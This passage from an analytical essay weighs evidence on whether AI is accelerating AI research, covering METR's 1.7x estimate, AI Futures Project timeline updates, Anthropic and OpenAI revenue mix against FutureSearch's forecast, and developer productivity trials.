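| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× | 1.3× |
| Main estimate | 1.9× | 1.7× |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9× | 2.5× |

The assumption that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is a guess. If AI caused only half of it, the main estimate would fall from 1.7 to about 1.45. Benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and progress may be slower on tasks without them.

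Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and state its overall conclusions freely, so its estimate deserves more weight than the company's own claims. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers have to trust its choice among them.

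### What Anthropic told investors

According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. To meet the threshold, overall progress in capabilities must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

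A company can be sued for misleading investors in an S-1, which makes the statement more credible than one in a blog post. But companies have good reason to disclose any risk that might conceivably matter, and "may imminently" is vague about both likelihood and timing. The statement is also about research speed and includes no forecast of revenue from it.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Whether it has depends on how one reads the second condition. If the condition requires only that progress has doubled and that AI is the main cause, METR's estimate roughly meets it, but if AI alone must account for the doubling, a pace of 1.7 falls short. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July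 models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The November 2026 timelines update

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than trade it for a team of the world's best. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

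METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate, which they calculate is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In the scenario, OpenBrain was already improving its algorithms 50% faster in early 2026, but the 1.7 figure is for overall progress, which comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms. If each normally contributed half, speeding up algorithms by 50% would speed up overall progress by only 25%, and an overall pace of 1.7 would require algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast. The comparison therefore depends on how much of normal progress comes from algorithms.

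The authors then extrapolated in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent progress continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels keep rising | Late 2027 |
| AI's help with software research grows with capability | July or December 2027 |
| Self-reported productivity gains grow exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, limited to runs that match a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

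The straight-line method doesn't assume that automation will speed up research any further, but it still gives a date in 2027 because recent progress has been so fast. The February date is less robust, because requiring the model to also match a pace of 1.2 in May made its predictions slower.

The agreement among these methods is less impressive than the table suggests, because several of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. If Anthropic's recent models do unusually well on the benchmarks in the index, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. One year of progress at one laboratory is also a short record for projecting another year. The scenario speeds up sharply from here. In Dean's supplement, AI makes research 4 times as fast in early 2027 and 50 times as fast by the third quarter, so a pace of 1.7 tests only the scenario's slower early part.

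The group's own model gives another reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave a pace of 1.7 or more by November less than a 4% chance. The result should count against the model, but anyone who trusted the model should also suspect that the measurement is too high, particularly since METR itself would not be surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3. The group reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong, and published quickly because it considered the subject urgent.

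Revenue plays little part in this argument. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two new ways to forecast when AI would replace a company's programmers in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One was based on revenue, but they preferred the other, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up those programmers. By November they had a direct estimate of research speed, which pointed towards faster progress even though Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had just fallen from 144% to 47%.

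## Does the reported mix match the forecast

FutureSearch's breakdown describes one company in mid-2027, and no company reports its revenue in those categories. The closest available comparison combines Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue, which Nolan puts at $17 billion, with OpenAI's $10 billion, as reported in The Straits Times.

### Consumers' share of the combined revenue

Consumers paid OpenAI about $5 billion in the quarter. Anthropic's subscriptions brought in about $3.7 billion, but outsiders don't know how much of that came from individuals and how much from firms buying seats for their staff.

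| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Share of $27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly consumers | none | $5.0B | 19% |
| Consumers or businesses | $3.7B | none | 14% |
| Businesses and developers | $13.2B | $5.0B | 67% |

Consumers therefore supplied between 19% and 32% of the combined revenue, compared with 15% in FutureSearch's breakdown. But the 15% is for June 2027, and the breakdown has the shares changing quickly on the way there. A fairer comparison asks where each line would have been in August 2026 if it had grown at a steady rate from February 2025. August is 18 months into a period of 28 months, so

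$$R_{\text{Aug 2026}} = R_{2025}\left(\frac{R_{2027}}{R_{2025}}\right)^{18/28}$$

| | Early 2025 | August 2026, at steady growth | Mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | $3.8B (58%) | $9.0B (31%) | $14.5B (15%) |
| Enterprise | $2.3B (35%) | $8.4B (30%) | $17.4B (18%) |
| Agents | $0.5B (8%) | $11.2B (39%) | $62.6B (66%) |

FutureSearch published no figures for August 2026, so the middle column is interpolated. Its consumer share is 31%, near the top of the reported range. On this measure, the mix has moved away from consumers at least as fast as forecast.

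That agreement depends largely on which company earned more. Consumers supplied half of OpenAI's revenue and at most 22% of Anthropic's. If the two companies' revenues had been swapped, with OpenAI earning $17 billion and Anthropic $10 billion, and each company's consumer share had stayed the same, consumers would have supplied 31 to 40% of the total. The scenario's forecast was also meant for whichever company leads. Anthropic now leads by revenue, and its consumer share was already below the interpolated share.

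The two companies also count partner sales differently. If OpenAI counted them in full, as Anthropic does, its third-quarter revenue might be about $4 billion higher, assuming the same proportion as in its two September run rates. All of the added revenue would come from businesses, so consumers' share would fall to between 16% and 28%. If Anthropic instead counted partner sales on a net basis, as OpenAI does, consumers' share would be between 19% and 34%.

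### Counting agents narrowly and broadly

Between 68% and 81% of the combined revenue came from businesses and developers. The accounts don't show how much of that money paid for agents, but two rough estimates are possible.

A narrow count includes only products sold as agents. Claude Code brought in an estimated 18 to 30% of Anthropic's revenue, or $3.1 billion to $5.1 billion. OpenAI gives no figure for Codex, Dots or ChatGPT Work, so the table uses a range of $0 to $2.5 billion for them, with the full summer increase in business revenue as the upper limit. A broad count includes all metered business use. OpenAI doesn't separate metered use from seats, so its share could be anything up to the full $5 billion that businesses paid.

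| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Share of $27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: products sold as agents | $3.1B–$5.1B | $0–$2.5B | 11–28% |
| Broad: all metered business use | $13.2B | $0–$5.0B | 49–67% |

The agent share can therefore be 11% or 67% in the same quarter, depending on what counts as an agent. The top of the broad range is close to FutureSearch's 66%, but the match means little because it requires counting every office worker's ChatGPT seat as an agent, along with any program that uses Claude to sort incoming email.

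By agent revenue, FutureSearch meant something closer to the narrow count. Its examples were the named products Codex, Deep Research and Operator (an OpenAI agent that used a web browser). Its definition is narrower still, since four of its five kinds of agent were replacement workers that would need little oversight. The best-documented products of that kind answer customers' calls and messages. The companies that sell them earn at most about $3.1 billion a year in total, or 3% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue, and only part of that reaches the companies that train the models. Some coding agents also work unsupervised, but no published figure reports their revenue separately.

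Agents have sold about as well as the breakdown required, or better. Claude Code alone earns $12 billion to $20 billion a year, while the steady path had one company's agents at $11.2 billion by August 2026. But on the narrow count, agents make up 11 to 28% of revenue, well below the steady path's 39%, because Anthropic's other revenue grew much faster than FutureSearch expected.

### The claim that API sales would not drive growth

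Most of that other revenue is metered. FutureSearch considered API sales as a source of growth but rejected them in favour of agents. That prediction was wrong about how customers would pay. At Anthropic, metered revenue rose from $3.8 billion in 2025 to an annual rate of about $53 billion in the third quarter of 2026, accounting for 78% of the company's growth between those dates.

As a prediction about the work, it may still hold, because a customer who builds an agent on Claude pays by the token. In the middle estimate, Claude Code earned $4.1 billion in the quarter, and metered use outside Claude Code earned $10.5 billion. Let *x* be the part of the $10.5 billion that paid for agents of any kind, including other companies' coding tools. Agents earned more than ordinary API use if

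$$4.1 + 10.5x > 10.5(1 - x)$$

which is true when *x* is above about 30%. The estimate of coding's share assumed that a quarter of this metered revenue was coding, and some of that was surely plain autocomplete. Customer service bots and document-processing agents would have to make up the difference. That seems more likely than not, though Anthropic's disclosures can't settle it.

The mistake about billing matters even if the claim about work was right. A metered price is based on the cost of running the model rather than on a salary, so agents have to do much more work to reach the forecast's dollar figure.

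### How the forecasters graded themselves

AI Futures Project has compared the revenue forecast in its AI 2027 scenario with events at least twice, using total revenue each time. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put OpenAI's revenue run rate at about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Revenue was one of the few measures ahead of the forecast. Across all the quantitative predictions, progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The speed-up of AI research was also behind, largely because the project had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025.

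According to the same review, the scenario has the leading company reaching $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Anthropic's run rate had passed $80 billion by the end of October, but The Straits Times reported that the company was seeking a valuation of only $1.4 trillion for its November listing. That is about 17 times annual revenue, compared with about 45 times in the scenario. Investors may doubt Anthropic's profit margins or its safety from competitors, but whatever the reason, they did not value its revenue as if they expected the scenario's next stage to follow.

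By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. It also used revenue to forecast when a laboratory would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method fits a curve relating the leading company's revenue to a general index of AI capability. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters then guessed how high revenue would be when AI reached that milestone. They expected revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. If Anthropic sustained its third-quarter growth rate for a year, its revenue would grow a little under fivefold.

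This method counts all revenue equally, so a billion dollars from advertisements would move the forecast date as much as a billion from coding agents. Only the coding revenue, however, is evidence about whether AI can replace programmers. The paper lists related weaknesses: revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company gives to customers, and nobody knows what revenue to expect at the milestone.

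The revenue mix did come up in April, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cited Claude Code's $2.5 billion run rate as a sign that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". In that update, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the same coding milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The formal reasons were the longer tasks models completed in METR's tests and the quality of a new Claude model, with revenue as supporting evidence.

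### What slower forecasts led people to expect

Coding revenue is evidence for short timelines only if forecasts of slower progress implied it was unlikely. Two such forecasts from 2025 are detailed enough to check, and they differ from each other almost as much as they differ from *AI 2027*.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that research is a smaller part of the economy than AI executives suppose. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Privately funded research and development contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and adding public research raises the contribution to 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth of the growth. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett therefore expected most AI revenue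 to come from automating tasks unrelated to research.

They also doubted that research could be automated first. They judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job. The rest involve laboratory equipment, coordination with colleagues or long projects. They expected that by the time AI could do the whole job, it could also do most others, and workers everywhere would already have gone through several disruptive waves of automation. They thought that better AI algorithms need experiments as well as ideas, so a shortage of chips would soon hold back even a very large staff of automated AI researchers.

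In an interview with Patel, Erdil defended an estimate of around 30 years until AI can do everything a remote worker does. Tamay Besiroglu, the other guest, estimated about five years less.

The revenue figures only partly support this view. Most of the programmers who pay for Claude Code presumably do ordinary work, such as maintaining banking systems and shopping sites, so a boom in coding tools doesn't show that most of the revenue comes from research. Erdil and Barnett had also listed coding among the abstract reasoning tasks that looked easiest to automate. But one occupation supplies about half of the largest seller's revenue, so the automation so far is hardly broad. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve almost twice as fast as before is a harder problem for their view, because the estimated speedup came before AI had displaced workers across the economy.

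Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the other view in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to the industrial revolution, but expect its effects to take as long as electricity's did, because firms have to reorganise before they can use a new technology well. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the thesis and explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between it and *AI 2027*.

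*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, published in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter in June 2026, applies the idea from the essay of the same name as the newsletter to programmers. It argues that software work has three layers: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can answer for. Agents have compressed the middle layer, but the other two remain because they depend on knowing what users need and being accountable for failures. Cheaper software also creates demand for more software, so engineers may end up with more work.

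On this account, coding agents could sell extremely well and change employment only slowly. Adoption was fast because programming has few regulatory barriers and is where the models are most advanced. However, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote this after the sales had happened, and a 2025 essay about slow diffusion would have led few readers to expect Claude Code's growth. A month later, Narayanan (2026) added in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the whole framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance from AI that improves itself. Customer revenue is a poor test of this condition, the framework's weakest point, because self-improvement would begin inside a laboratory.

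### A worked example

Suppose someone in early 2025 put the probability of transformative AI within a few years at 20%, or odds of one to four. The observation *E* is that by late 2026 coding supplies at least a quarter of revenue at the highest-earning AI company. All probabilities here are illustrative.

| *P(E* given near*)* | *P(E* given far*)* | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "near" afterwards |
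|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 1.1 | 22% |
| 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 29% |
| 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 50% |
| 60% | 70% | 0.9 | 18% |

The result depends mostly on the second column, where there is a good case for a high number. Code assistants were already the most common use of generative AI in companies in 2024, and Copilot had a run rate of $400 million before Claude Code existed. Anyone extrapolating from those facts would have expected coding to lead in a slow world too. The first two rows therefore seem the most reasonable, and they raise a 20% probability to between 22% and 29%.

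The amount AI companies earn is more surprising than where the money comes from. The AI Digest ran a survey on 2025 progress that Epoch AI describes as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview". Its forecasters underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, according to the AI Futures Project. One participant, who published the results on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. If models improved less than this forecaster expected but earned far more, revenue is an unreliable guide to capability.

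A second calculation uses FutureSearch's median forecast, in which OpenAI's agents earn $3.7 billion in mid-2027 and none of those agents does software engineering. Someone who believed that forecast might have given a coding agent with sales above $10 billion in 2026 a 40% chance in a fast world and a 5% chance in an ordinary one. For that person, such sales have a likelihood ratio of 8 and raise the probability of "near" from 20% to 67%.

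But such a person should also consider that FutureSearch may have misjudged the ordinary world, because a large surprise is partly evidence against the model that made it surprising, as well as evidence about the timeline. If 5% and 30% are equally likely to be the correct figure, the average is 17.5%, which lowers the ratio to 2.3 and the final probability to 36%.

Agents that replace workers outside programming still earn very little, which is evidence for a slow world. If that had a 50% chance of happening in a fast world and an 80% chance in a slow one, its ratio is 0.625. Multiplying this by the 1.6 from the second row of the table gives 1, which returns the probability to 20%. The multiplication is valid only if the 50% and 80% already assume coding's success. Someone who thinks laboratories in a fast world would concentrate on coding and neglect customer service might raise the 50%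 to 70%, which would give a probability of 26%.

### Whether paying for coding tools means working faster

Sceptics of short timelines can reasonably object that this revenue doesn't prove anyone works faster. Their best evidence is a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Sales don't measure usefulness if customers can buy a tool that slows them down.

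The trial is now mainly of historical interest, since it tested tools from before Claude Code was widely used. In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect:

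| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers these new results unreliable, and probably too low because the trial lost the people and tasks for which AI helps most. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any single task had taken.

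These developers turned down $50 an hour to work on projects of their own choosing, so they evidently value the tools, though perhaps for making the work more pleasant rather than faster. Self-reports can't separate the two. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong developers had been about their own speed in 2025.

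The best experiment behind the objection no longer supports it, but the objection still has some merit. The evidence now favours a real speed-up, but no trial gives a reliable estimate of its size. Revenue doesn't give one either, because a firm will pay $1,500 a month for a tool even if it makes a well-paid engineer only 15% faster.

### Coding as the skill that AI research needs

Believers in short timelines could object that *AI 2027* predicts coding's lead over customer service, so the weakness of other agents shouldn't count against the scenario at all. In the scenario, models learn coding before the rest of AI research. The chapter on early 2026 is titled "Coding Automation", and in August the AI Futures Project judged it very accurate.

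The first half of this objection is right, but coding would probably lead even if AI progress were slow. The objection can justify raising the probability that coding leads if progress is fast, but not lowering that probability if progress is slow.

How much faster coding speeds up research matters more, and two findings from 2026 give very different answers, though both start from an eightfold increase in code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic accomplishes, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. AI as Normal Technology cites a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub in which agents also raised the amount of code eightfold but raised the number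 of software releases by only 30%.

A simple model shows what separates the two. Let output be the amount of code raised to a power *w*, the weight of coding in the whole job, with everything else unchanged:

$$\text{output multiple} = 8^{w}$$

Output doubles if *w* is one-third and rises by 30% if *w* is about one-eighth. The same newsletter cites a review of earlier studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. Using those shares as *w* gives output multiples from 1.2 to 3.6, so the earlier studies are compatible with either a doubling or a 30% increase.

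Releases and lines of code are both imperfect measures of output. Releases vary in size, and a developer who writes eight times as much code may put more into each one. At Anthropic, the same work could take more lines now that a model writes the code. The weight may also differ between the two settings, because a company that ships software has to satisfy its users and stand behind the product, while a researcher can discard an experiment's code once the result is in. If so, agents might speed up AI research considerably more than they speed up the software industry, and customers' experience would understate the effect on research.

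The supply of chips can still limit the effect. When Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed, the AI Futures Project itself thought AI research overall had sped up much less, because experiments need computing power no matter how quickly people write the code.

### Observations that would separate the views

The three views differ on what comes after coding. The table shows what each suggests for the next year or two. These predictions are inferred from the authors' arguments, as none of them has stated the predictions in this form.

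| | *AI 2027* | Erdil and Barnett | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents for work other than coding | Sales surge late, after AI research speeds up | Sales grow widely before AI can take over research | Sales grow slowly, mostly as tools for staff |
| Price of an agent beside a wage | High for the best agents | Rises as agents take over whole jobs | Stays at the level of a tool |
| Payroll in affected occupations | Falls suddenly | Falls in one occupation after another | Holds up or grows, with different tasks |

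The share of revenue from non-coding agents is the easiest of these to follow. Agents that complete customer service cases would have to earn between six and 40 times as much as now to match Anthropic's coding revenue. A rise of that size by the end of 2027 would be difficult to reconcile with slow diffusion. But *AI 2027* and Erdil and Barnett both expect broad automation, so the rise would not show which of them is right. The test between them is whether AI research accelerates sharply before most office work has changed much.

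Prices are informative mainly if they rise. On Enterprise plans, employers pay an average of at most $18,000 a year per user for Claude Code, even for the heaviest users. A rise to half of an engineer's pay would be hard to explain unless agents were doing work that the firm would otherwise hire people to do. Prices that stay low would be much weaker evidence that agents aren't doing such work, since competition alone could keep them low.

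The third observation is money moving from payroll to AI, and layoffs are a poor measure of it. AI as Normal Technology cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they had put to use. New York now asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company had said yes, and its cuts affected 46 of about 25,000 workers. Firms may have reasons not to report AI as a cause, though the surveys suggest that many are eager to credit AI when they talk to investors.

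Slower hiring is the more likely source of savings. The newsletter also cites Federal Reserve economists who estimate that employment of American software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that comes to about 90,000 fewer jobs for every million engineers. At an assumed cost of $150,000 a year per engineer, employers would be saving $13.5 billion a year for every million engineers. Anthropic's coding revenue is running at about $30 billion a year worldwide. The two amounts are close enough that some of the money spent on coding agents could already be coming from what firms save by hiring fewer engineers. However, the estimate leaves out self-employment, so some of these engineers may be working for themselves.

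A stronger test would track individual firms' engineering payroll, AI bill and software output. If payroll fell for several quarters while the AI bill rose and the firm kept shipping software, agents would be replacing engineers. If all three rose together, agents would be making engineers more valuable to employ.
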